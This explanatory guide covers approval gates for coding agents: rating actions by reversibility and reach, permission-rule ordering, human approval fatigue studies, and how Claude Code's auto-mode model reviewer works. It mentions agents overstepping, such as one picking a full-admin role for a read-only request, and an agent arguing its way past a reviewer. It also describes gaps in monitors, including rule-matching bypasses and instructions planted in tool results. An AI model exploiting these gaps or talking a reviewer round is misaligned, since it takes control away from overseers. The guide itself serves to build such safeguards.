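Reasoning should stay optional when difficulty varies from step to step and mistakes are easy to undo, as in most coding and research. A model with built-in thinking often doesn't need a separate think tool for this, and Anthropic currently gives the same advice for Claude. In customer service, the builder should first tell the agent what to disclose before each decision, and add compulsory thinking only if it improves results with that instruction in place.

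The reasoning stage is best left out for single lookups, simple instructions and independent calls the agent can make in parallel. It is also best left out for tool selection, unless a test with the builder's own model shows a benefit. A builder should also remove the stage if the model starts to describe actions without taking them, or takes fewer readings before it acts. Both problems are easy to miss because the reasoning may still look sensible, but counting the tool calls reveals them.

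## Choosing which actions need approval

The router can hold an action for approval only if the builder has decided which actions to hold. If the harness asks about everything, users stop reading the requests. If it asks about too little, an irreversible mistake gets through. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, address this by rating each action on how easily someone can undo it and how much damage it could do. A builder can apply the idea in four steps:

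1. List every tool the agent can call. For a general tool such as a shell, list the kinds of command the agent is likely to run.
2. Rate how hard each action would be to undo.
3. Rate its reach, meaning whose files, systems or information it affects.
4. Assign it to one of four outcomes: run, run and report, ask, or forbid.

### Reversibility and reach

An action is reversible if someone can actually restore the earlier state. A nightly backup can restore a deleted database, but not the orders that arrived after it was made. Someone also has to notice the mistake while the backup still exists.

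The table gives a starting point for combining the two ratings.

| | Affects only the user's own files | Affects systems a team shares | Affects the public or outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Run | Run | Run, unless the request carries private data |
| Easy to undo | Run | Run and report | Ask |
| Hard to undo | Ask | Ask | Ask or forbid |

The top row has an exception because an agent can leak information by reading. If it puts a customer's name in a web search, the search engine receives the name.

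A single score can also combine the ratings. Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 10 to grade harm in real coding sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A single score makes setting a threshold easy, but separate ratings are more useful for choosing an outcome, since "run and report" suits only actions that the user can undo.

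Forbidding an action makes sense when the agent never needs it or the user has no authority to approve it. If users need a forbidden action, they will probably run it themselves or turn the gate off.

The law can also limit which actions a builder leaves to the agent. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. It doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a postponement in July 2026 means these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

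### Rating the whole action

A rating should cover an action's arguments and destination as well as its tool, because the same tool can do harmless and destructive things. On its own, `git branch` lists the branches on the user's computer. With `-d` it deletes a branch unless the branch contains unmerged work, and with `-D` it deletes the branch regardless. A rule that allows every command beginning with `git branch` therefore allows all three.

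The same problem affects the team's server. `git push` normally uploads new work, but with `--delete` it removes a branch, and with `--force` (a force-push) it replaces a branch's history and can discard colleagues' commits.

Whether a command needs approval can depend on its destination. Anthropic points out that a push may be routine if it goes to a team's private repository but a leak if it goes to a public one. The harness has to check which repository the push will go to and who can read it.

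Rules that match the text of a command are an unreliable way to choose which actions need approval. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's permission rules, a rule blocking `git push` doesn't match `git -C . push`, which has the same effect. Allow rules can also match more than intended. Devbox runs other commands in a prepared environment, so a rule allowing `devbox run *` also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which tries to delete everything in the current directory.

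A narrower tool makes the rules more dependable. With `delete_branch(location, name)`, the harness can read the location directly instead of interpreting a shell command. Docker's *Permissions* documentation for its agent runner describes rules that check arguments this way, such as one that blocks file writes only when the path begins with `/etc/`, where many systems keep their settings.

Even these rules can miss a call when the model leaves out an argument. In Claude Code, a rule on a tool's parameter never matches a call that omits the parameter, and the rule is checked against the parameter's original text, before short names are converted to full ones. If a deletion tool used the server by default, a similar rule that required approval only when `location` was "server" would miss a call with no location. The harness should fill in defaults and resolve names before it applies the policy.

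### A policy for the branch agent

Applying both ratings to the branch agent gives the following policy. It treats deletions and force-pushes differently depending on what they would affect.

| Action | How hard it is to undo | Whom it affects | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| List branches | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Run |
| Delete a local branch whose work is also on the server | Easy | The user | Run and report |
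| Delete a local branch with the only copy of some work | Possible for a limited time, with some skill | The user | Ask |
| Delete a branch on the server | Hard unless someone has a copy | The team | Ask, showing each branch's owner |
| Force-push to the user's own feature branch | Hard if no one has the old version | The user and anyone using the branch | Ask |
| Force-push to the team's main branch | Hard | The whole team | Forbid |
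| Change its own permissions | Easy | Everyone whom later actions could affect | Forbid |

Before a local deletion, the harness should check whether the server has the branch's latest commit. If it can't determine this, it should request approval. Unlike requiring approval for every local deletion, this avoids requests in the common case where the user loses nothing.

A vague request shouldn't count as approval for any action marked "ask". Anthropic applies the same principle in auto mode, where "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push but "force-push this branch" does.

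The ratings have to include what an action makes possible, as the last row shows. Editing a settings file could change every other policy in the table to "run". If the ratings considered only the edit itself, it would qualify to run without approval, because it is easy to reverse and may affect only one computer.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge et al., 2026) describes a policy that takes this into account. The system lets scientists use coding agents to build and run computations on shared clusters. The agents can edit files in the user's project and data folders without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, because an edit to the agent's configuration, or to the file of commands that runs when a terminal opens, could change the agent's permissions. The branch agent has no reason to edit either file, so its policy can forbid both edits.

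### The order of the rules

One action can match several rules, so the harness needs an order for applying them. Huang and Zhou check for forbidden actions first, as the router described earlier does, then apply allow rules and send everything else to a person.

Docker checks allow rules before ask rules, but Claude Code applies deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules. If a builder allows `git *` and adds an ask rule for `git push *`, Docker's runner matches the allow rule first and runs the push, while Claude Code matches the ask rule first and holds the push for approval. A builder using Docker's order has to narrow the allow rule, because an ask rule won't create an exception to it.

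A more specific rule doesn't automatically take priority over a broader one. In Claude Code, a rule denying `aws *`, which covers all commands for Amazon's cloud service, blocks the listing command `aws s3 ls` even if another rule allows it. To permit that command, the builder has to write a narrower deny rule that doesn't cover it.

Docker also lets the user choose what happens to actions that match no rule. Its runner labels each one safe, destructive or unknown. In "balanced" mode, it runs the safe ones and asks the user to approve the others. In "restricted" mode, intended for unattended runs, it blocks the others instead of asking. "Strict" mode asks about everything, and "autonomous" mode runs everything. All four modes sensibly treat unknown actions like destructive ones.

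### Choosing what one approval covers

An approval can cover a single action, a batch, a whole plan or every action inside a boundary. Broader approvals reduce the number of requests but let through more actions that the user hasn't examined.

Approving a single action permits only that action with its exact arguments, so users can face many requests. Wang and colleagues note that one task, such as reorganising a program's login code, can produce dozens of prompts in Claude Code. Each prompt interrupts the user's own work and shows only a small part of what the agent is doing.

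Approving a batch lets through any item the user overlooks. The branch agent could put all fourteen deletions in one request, which would be much faster to review than fourteen separate ones, but the user might miss the colleague's paused project in the list. The request should group branches by owner and let the user remove individual ones. The approval should cover only the branches left on the list, not every branch that matches the agent's search pattern.

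A plan makes the purpose of the work easier to judge, and users reject plans much more often than single actions. The risk is in the details the plan leaves open. For example, a user might approve a plan to "delete branches that have been idle for ninety days" but object after seeing which branches it includes.

Approving a plan may also change the rules for later actions. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the user chooses a permission mode while approving the plan. One option requires approval for each edit, while another lets a model review the actions. The chosen mode determines which actions run without the user's approval, so an action that the plan didn't mention may still run. For the plan itself to limit the agent, the harness has to turn it into a list of permitted actions and require approval for anything else.

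A boundary covers a place, such as a project directory or a sandbox with no network access, rather than a task. In Codex, OpenAI separates the sandbox, which limits what commands can do, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask. Under the "on-request" policy, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that automatically approving sandboxed actions reduced approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

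Everything inside the boundary can run, including actions the user would have refused. When Claude Code is set to accept edits automatically, it also runs `rm`, the shell's delete command, on most files in the working directory without asking. If that directory contains the only copy of a week's work, the boundary won't protect it. A network boundary has a similar weakness for the branch agent, because permission to fetch branches from the team's server may also let it delete them there.

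A policy can combine different units. Thareja and colleagues use a boundary for ordinary edits, but their system requires approval every time an agent submits a computation to the cluster, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands. Their case studies show these controls working in a deployed system, but don't measure how many mistakes the controls prevent.

### What production systems do

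Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 production systems, including coding agents, business platforms and agents that operate computers. They found runtime approval in fifteen and written policies in fourteen. As of April 2026, sixteen let people restrict the agent's scope, for example to certain directories or tools. Many of the systems combined these methods.

The survey breaks the design of an approval gate into six choices.

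| Choice | Options that Wang and colleagues describe |
|---|---|
| What the user approves | A command, a batch, a plan, a file change or wider permissions |
| How much one decision covers | One command, one tool, one plan or a whole session |
| When the system asks | Before every action, at a sandbox boundary, when it detects a risk or when the agent is unsure |
| How the user can answer | Yes or no, yes with a lasting permission, an edited action or a comment |
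| How the system limits prompts | Remembered answers, sandboxing, plan approval or permission for the session |
| What the user sees | A bare question, the command, an explanation of the risk, the exact file changes or a summary with more detail on request |

Systems usually gave the most information when they asked the user to approve file changes or plans. Requests to run a single command were more common, but they often showed only the command. Many of these prompts also let the user grant a lasting permission, so someone could approve a whole class of actions after seeing one example with little explanation.

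Wang and colleagues argue that the widespread use of approvals, scope limits and written policies shows that human participation is more reliable than automated checks. The survey is weak evidence for this, because companies may have copied one another and a feature's popularity doesn't show how much harm it prevents. Wang and colleagues also describe current approval systems as too demanding for users.

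The survey is also out of date on automation. It found no production system that automatically checked actions against the user's intent, but Claude Code now does this by default in many sessions. The survey is still useful as a list of design choices, but not as evidence of which work best.

### How allow rules widen

Users often create allow rules to avoid answering the same question again. When a Claude Code user approves `npm test` and selects "don't ask again", the program saves a rule for `npm test *` that applies to later sessions in the same repository. Permission to edit files lasts only until the current session ends.

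The asterisk matches any text, so its position determines how much the rule allows. `git log *` allows only `git log` commands, while `git *` allows every git command, including deletions on the server. `python *` allows almost anything, because Python will run whatever program the model writes. A user who adds that rule to avoid approving one test script also permits programs that delete files or send data elsewhere.

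Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a shell allow rule. It also reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which in practice also allow any command. Depending on whether the last two percentages refer to all active users or only to those with allow rules, either 48% or about 24% (48% of 49.5%) of active users had effectively turned off approval for shell commands.

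Both figures are high, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 62% of users had selected "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default, so it had an interest in showing the old system's weaknesses. The figures measure how much users had allowed, but not how often those permissions led to harm.

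Permissions mostly grow because adding one solves an immediate problem, while removing one brings back the prompts. Wang and colleagues found that few systems helped users narrow permissions later. Claude Code has a screen where users can see and delete each rule, but they have to remember to check it.

A builder can reduce this drift by having the harness save the narrowest useful rule, give it an expiry date and refuse allow rules for programs that can run arbitrary code. The harness can also leave out the "don't ask again" option for actions such as deleting a branch on the server. Claude Code offers a lasting permission only when the prompt can show everything the permission would allow, so the user at least has a chance to notice its scope.

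### Learning from past answers

A harness could also reduce approval prompts by predicting the user's answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues) tested this for decisions about sharing personal data. In the study, 205 online participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided which information it could share in scenarios about subjects such as health, finance and entertainment.

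Their prediction system gives a language model examples of the user's earlier decisions, then combines the model's prediction with the decisions of people who have similar preferences. It predicted participants' choices with 85.1% accuracy. Without any history from the user, accuracy was 66.9%, and adding the user's answers to one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8%.

When the system made only high-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%. It made no prediction in the other cases, so a harness using this approach would have to ask the user about those. This is a reasonable use of the method because even a modest number of past answers could remove some routine questions.

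The experiment covered only data sharing, so the results don't show that a harness could safely predict approval for deleting branches or making payments. Participants also responded to imagined situations, in which a bad choice had no consequences for them. Some gave the assistant too much or too little permission, and a system that learns from their answers can reproduce those mistakes.

High accuracy can also hide the failures that matter most. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a predictor that always predicted approval would be right 97% of the time but stop no actions. A better test would separately measure how many of the user's refusals the predictor catches and how many dangerous actions it would let through.

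Learned permissions are best suited to frequent actions that are easy to undo. If the system confidently predicts that the user would approve such an action, the harness can run it and report the result. If the system predicts a refusal or is unsure, the harness should ask the user. It should always ask about rare or irreversible actions, because the user's past answers may not include a comparable case. Wang and colleagues suggest a more cautious use, in which a model drafts permission rules and the user edits them before they take effect.

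## How well people review what agents ask to do

A policy can send every dangerous action to a person and still fail, because the person may approve them. How often that happens depends on how many requests the person sees, what each request shows and what else they are trying to do.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic measured how well 1,053 professional testers reviewed agents' requests, and published the result in August 2026. It hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for that study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered.

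Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). A model reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). With this many sessions, chance could plausibly shift the human figure by only about 2 percentage points either way, so any serious doubt about the result has to be about how the test was set up.

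People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with repeated requests. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start, which could explain some of the drop.

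Fatigue within a session explains only part of the problem. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may have picked up the habit of approving prompts from other software, not understood the command, or not read it.

The idea that people stop reading repeated prompts comes from older research on security warnings. This effect is called habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that users click through more than 90% of browser warnings about insecure connections without reading them. That rate doesn't hold for every warning, since a warning's design strongly affects whether it works (Akhawe and Felt, 2013, cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*).

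### What a person adds to a model

Anthropic gives the two totals and the number of commands that only one of the reviewers caught. The rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer can stop a command by refusing it, the two together stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. The model alone stops 89.0%, so adding the person raises the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points.

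A human reviewer is a poor backup for the model partly because people did worst on the commands the model let through, where they were most needed. They refused only 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands the model blocked. Whatever led the model to allow a command seems to have made it look acceptable to people too.

The rule for combining the two answers matters even more. If people could overrule the model's blocks and decided as these testers did, they would let through 800 of the 937 commands that the model had stopped, leaving a catch rate of 13%. People would presumably look harder at a command if they knew a model had blocked it, but the experiment didn't test that. It also didn't test having a person review only the few requests that a model can't settle.

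The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A builder also needs to know the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions that a reviewer blocks.

### Which way the experiment might mislead

Anthropic sells the model reviewer, and its account doesn't list the dangerous commands used, so outsiders can't check whether they resemble the commands the model was built to catch. A favourable choice of commands would widen the gap.

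The testers had no work of their own at stake. A developer who might lose a week's code would probably read more carefully, so this probably made people look like worse reviewers than they are. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual, although in a coding study they may have put that extra care into the code.

The command was also unrelated to the task, which could have raised or lowered the human figure. An unrelated command should stand out and be easier to catch than a real mistake that grows out of the work, such as deleting fourteen branches after a request to clean up. But the agent's earlier steps had led up to a different, harmless command, so a tester who followed those steps and only glanced at the prompt had good reason to click "approve". An unrelated action is probably easy for the model to block, so 89% may be higher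 than it would manage on ordinary mistakes.

These doubts affect the size of the gap more than the practical conclusion. Even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve 59% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the model reviewer. This supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm.

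People did much better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group reviewed each action themselves, a second relied on a model reviewer, and a third wrote rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that the first group blocked roughly 60% of the overreaching actions and the model about 54%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

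The two experiments differ in ways that probably explain the contrast. Yan's participants saw at most 18 requests, about familiar things such as spending money or sending a message, and should have refused more than a third of the actions. Anthropic's testers reviewed shell commands, and only one in a whole session was planted. People seem able to review requests that are few, understandable and quite often wrong, but coding agents mostly produce many requests that are hard to understand and rarely wrong.

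### Reading a 97% approval rate

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from 93% in its March 2026 account of the model reviewer. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but the rate alone isn't proof of this.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are bad. A careful reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as a careless one who refuses 30 at random and, on average, stops about one of the bad ones. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were bad, which is why the planted command is much better evidence than the usage figures.

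Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they don't say yes to everything. But a plan contains many choices that a user might want changed, and rejecting a plan often just means "do it another way", so the difference between 39% and 3% isn't good evidence of a difference in attention.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight that people tend to confuse. Perceived oversight is how carefully people think they checked an agent's work, behavioural oversight is what they did to check it, and effective oversight is whether they found and dealt with a planted defect. Asking developers about their habits measures only perceived oversight.

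In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Some of these approvals will have been reasonable, since familiar, low-risk actions don't need close review.

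The survey offers little evidence that conscientious or well-informed developers review agents' actions more reliably. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without careful review, compared with 67% of the rest, which is not a clear difference. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Wu and colleagues found that this second difference remained after they accounted for how long and how often people had used agents.

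Surveyed developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands, production changes or access to sensitive data without reviewing them. The survey can't show cause and effect, but a diff gives a reviewer something definite to check, which a command often doesn't.

### Turning the gate off

Some users deal with frequent approval requests by switching them off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had misused files or had a flaw that would let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 of the 105, the agent was running with automatic approval, so nobody reviewed the action. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. A few reports involved both problems.

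Approval requests can be uninformative. When told to replace one word in a file, Codex asked permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, replaced the word and then searched for the result. Short commands can be just as opaque. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

People post about disasters and not about the approvals that went well, so 105 out of 290 doesn't measure how often review fails. The breakdown still suggests that a builder should worry at least as much about users abandoning the gate as about users misreading a request.

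Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

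Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work and intervene. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to hand over control from the start. Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

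Watching an agent can help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent as it used websites containing dark patterns, designs that manipulate visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. They were less likely to fall for the patterns in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected. But eight participants said they often missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen. Users who step away will miss every action, and even those who are watching can prevent a deletion only if they interrupt before the command runs.

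### Fewer requests

The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public interface are irreversible, or two in every 250. The estimate relies on a model's classification of each call and averages over very different agents, but it suggests that a gate limited to irreversible actions would rarely interrupt anyone.

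Yan's experiment shows that prompting people less often isn't enough to make them catch more overreach. Participants who wrote standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, participants had personally approved 133. Writing the rules also took time, and participants didn't reliably spend less time overall.

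The three groups' systems differed in several ways, so Yan can't say which difference weakened the protection. People who had just set up rules may have felt they had already dealt with the danger. Whatever the reason, a builder shouldn't assume that people will read ten requests more carefully than eighteen.

Tests with real agents show that a harness can ask for approval less often without hindering the work. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that lets an agent work freely inside the project and asks for approval only when the agent tries to access files outside it. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 approvals per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about equally often. A script approved every request, so the tests measured how often the agent was interrupted, not how well people review requests.

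### Showing effects instead of commands

The remaining requests should tell the reviewer what will happen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports the best test of this so far, in which 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces to make twelve decisions about a simulated agent's proposals. Half of the proposals broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user lets the agent send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file that it had earlier filled with the raw invoices.

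| What the request showed | Unsafe proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

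The last interface showed the user's original words at the top, then the file's history beside the exact action, and finally one sentence connecting them: this attachment contains raw invoice rows, and approving will send it to the auditor. The interface didn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer had to decide whether it was one.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts cut unsafe approvals by another 8 points, but with 20 people per interface, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of 4. Rearranging also didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps: the two fuller interfaces each led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

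Half of the proposals these volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to be suspicious. Even when the request gave the least detail, they refused 45% of the unsafe proposals, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The choice of interface may matter less when nearly every request is harmless and the reviewer is in a hurry.

Better, more detailed requests also take longer to read. At 33.2 seconds each, a hundred would take 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the short descriptions. The builder therefore has to cut the number of requests before detailed ones are practical.

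An interface can show an action's effects only if software can work them out. In a separate test, the monitor behind the fourth interface detected 89.2% of violations, and a reviewer would get no warning about the rest. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested reports of effects with coding agents, using a model as the reviewer instead of a person. With a report of each command's observed effects, the model blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching safe ones. Without the report, it blocked 61.8% of the safe ones. People might benefit too, since they can't see a command's effects in its text either.

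For the branch deletion, the raw request would be a single line beginning `git push origin --delete`, followed by fourteen names. A request built around the effect might look like this:

```
Delete 14 branches from the team's server?

You asked:         "clean up old branches"
Other people's:    5 branches, including
                   feature/export (Priya)
Yours:             9 branches
Who loses access:  everyone on the team
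Undo:              saved copies, kept for 30 days

[Keep all]   [Choose branches]   [Delete all 14]
```

The approval request starts with the branches most likely to be a mistake. It includes the user's own words for comparison, and the safe option is the easiest button to press. The harness, not the agent, should fill in every line from the command and the repository's records.

### Reviewing plans

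People review a plan before the agent starts the work, when changing course is easy. The 39% rejection rate shows that people use this chance, but not that they catch dangerous steps. None of the experiments here tested that by planting a harmful step in a plan.

Several tools now support this kind of review. *AgentClick* (2026) describes one that lets users edit a plan or a draft email before the agent continues. It demonstrates the tool in three walk-throughs but doesn't measure people's decisions. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a small test of a display that shows more clearly what an agent has already done. With it, eight people answered questions about agent runs in an average of 90 seconds instead of 145, and got 93% right instead of 80%. The test measured how well people understood the runs, but someone who understands a run can still approve the wrong next step.

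Plan review is therefore best used to catch misunderstandings early. For example, if the branch agent's plan included "delete idle branches on the team's server", a user who meant only local branches would probably notice.

### Making the reviewer give a reason

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose something close to a forced reasoning stage for people. The interface would prompt reviewers for their own view before showing them the agent's recommendation. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to settle on the first answer one sees. At high-stakes moments, it would also show a short question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

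They argue more broadly that supervising agents weakens the skills it requires. The more an agent does, the less people practice the task and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, tired users will teach it to write requests that are easy to approve.

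Their position paper draws on earlier research into automation, and they didn't test the proposal on people reviewing agents. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on the machine. A required reason can also become a formality for people, as it can for a model, and someone who has to give one many times a day may start typing "ok" each time.

A question with a checkable answer would be harder to get past without reading. Before deleting the fourteen branches, the harness could ask the user how many belong to other people and accept only "5". A correct answer would show that the user had read the list, though not that deleting those branches was a good idea. Such questions are irritating, so the harness should ask them only before the few actions that can do serious damage.

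Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and calling a break or changing reviewers when they don't. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar check and notes that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its policy allows. The harness has to block the planted action even if the reviewer approves it. Organisations should be careful with the results, because reviewers who expect them to count in a performance review may start refusing everything.

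### Making mistakes undoable

A person's approval matters much less if the harness can reverse the action. YoloFS makes file changes reversible by holding every change in a separate area and leaving the originals alone. At the end, it shows the user one list of changes to accept or discard. The agent can see what each command changed and return to an earlier state, but it can't make its own changes permanent.

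Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code on 11 small projects in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 projects. In the other 3, it mistook the damage for part of the job. For example, when a script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, the agent took this to be normal. The originals were still safe because nobody had accepted the changes.

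Those three cases would then depend on the user's final review, and the test didn't include real users. After an hour's work, a person could approve a long list of changes as carelessly as any prompt. But the list shows what actually happened, and the user has to read it only once.

Undo can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again, so YoloFS still asks before an agent reads sensitive files. It also covers only the user's own machine, so to make the branch deletion reversible, the harness would have to save a copy of each branch before deleting it from the server. The harness should also tell the five other owners about the deletion, since an owner like Priya is more likely to spot the mistake than the person who approved it.

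## Using a model as the first reviewer

Coding agents make too many requests for people to review carefully. Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by giving most of the reviewing to a second model, so a person handles only the actions this model stops or a rule reserves for people.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's engineering account of Claude Code's auto mode and Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, describe what happens to each action the agent proposes:

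1. The harness applies the user's own deny, ask and allow rules. It suspends allow rules that would permit any program at all, such as `python *`, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.
2. It runs actions that change nothing, such as file reads and searches, and most edits to files inside the project. Anthropic lets these edits through because version control allows the user to inspect them later.
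3. It sends almost everything else to the model reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project.
4. The reviewer answers with a single token, yes or no, to the question of whether to block. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it says no, the action runs.
5. If it says yes, the same model examines the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. The second answer is final.

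Most actions pass at step 4, so the reviewer reasons only when something looks wrong. The second check can reuse nearly all of the cached processing from the first because only the last instruction differs between them.

The reviewer's prompt has a fixed part that explains how to work out what a command really does. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer has to judge the script's contents. Users can edit the rest, which lists the systems to trust, the kinds of action to block and the exceptions. By default the reviewer trusts only the project and the servers already linked to it, so auto mode blocks routine uploads to a company's own storage until the company lists that storage as trusted.

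### What the reviewer doesn't see

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's prose and the tool results.

It removes the agent's prose because the agent might otherwise argue its way past the check. For example, an agent about to delete something could write that "this target is definitely agent-owned", and the reviewer might believe it. It also removes tool results because they can contain text from anyone, including planted instructions.

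Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs on a set of overreaching actions. Adding the prose and tool results made the reviewer less accurate. The reviewer missed the fewest overreaching actions when it was given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for because it wasn't given their requests.

The drawback of this design is that the reviewer often can't tell where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the agent may have looked up the ID or invented it. In the branch example, the reviewer would see fourteen names in the delete command but not the list of dates behind them, and it couldn't learn that one of the projects is Priya's. It could still block the deletion, but only because the user never named those branches or the server.

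The reviewer blocks some harmless commands for the same reason. If the agent proposes a forced delete whose target is a variable that was never set in the visible conversation, the reviewer blocks it until the agent writes out the full path.

Anthropic has since restored some of the missing facts by having the harness collect them. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and gives the result to the reviewer. Anthropic also added a check on whether a push is going to a public or private repository. This is a good compromise, because the reviewer gets evidence that the agent didn't select.

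A builder who copies the design should have the harness strip out any `reason` field before the reviewer sees a tool call. The field makes the model think before it deletes something, but it is part of the call, so a reviewer that reads tool calls will also read the agent's argument. Anthropic similarly removes the descriptions attached to tool calls and keeps only the part that will run.

Delegated work needs its own check because the main agent's instruction appears in the helper agent's conversation where a user's message would normally be. A task that the user never requested would therefore look authorised. Auto mode reviews the task before the helper starts, each action the helper takes, and the whole history when the helper finishes. If this last review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the helper's report, with a warning at the top.

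### After a refusal

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as an observation, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path instead of working around the block. In most sessions, the reason is now only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Because the run continues, a false alarm usually leads to one retry, whereas stopping the whole run would lose an hour's work.

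Anthropic gives an example from its own staff. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The reviewer blocked it because the role went far beyond the request. (Anthropic picked this case, so it illustrates the mechanism and says nothing about how often it works.)

After 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the next request.

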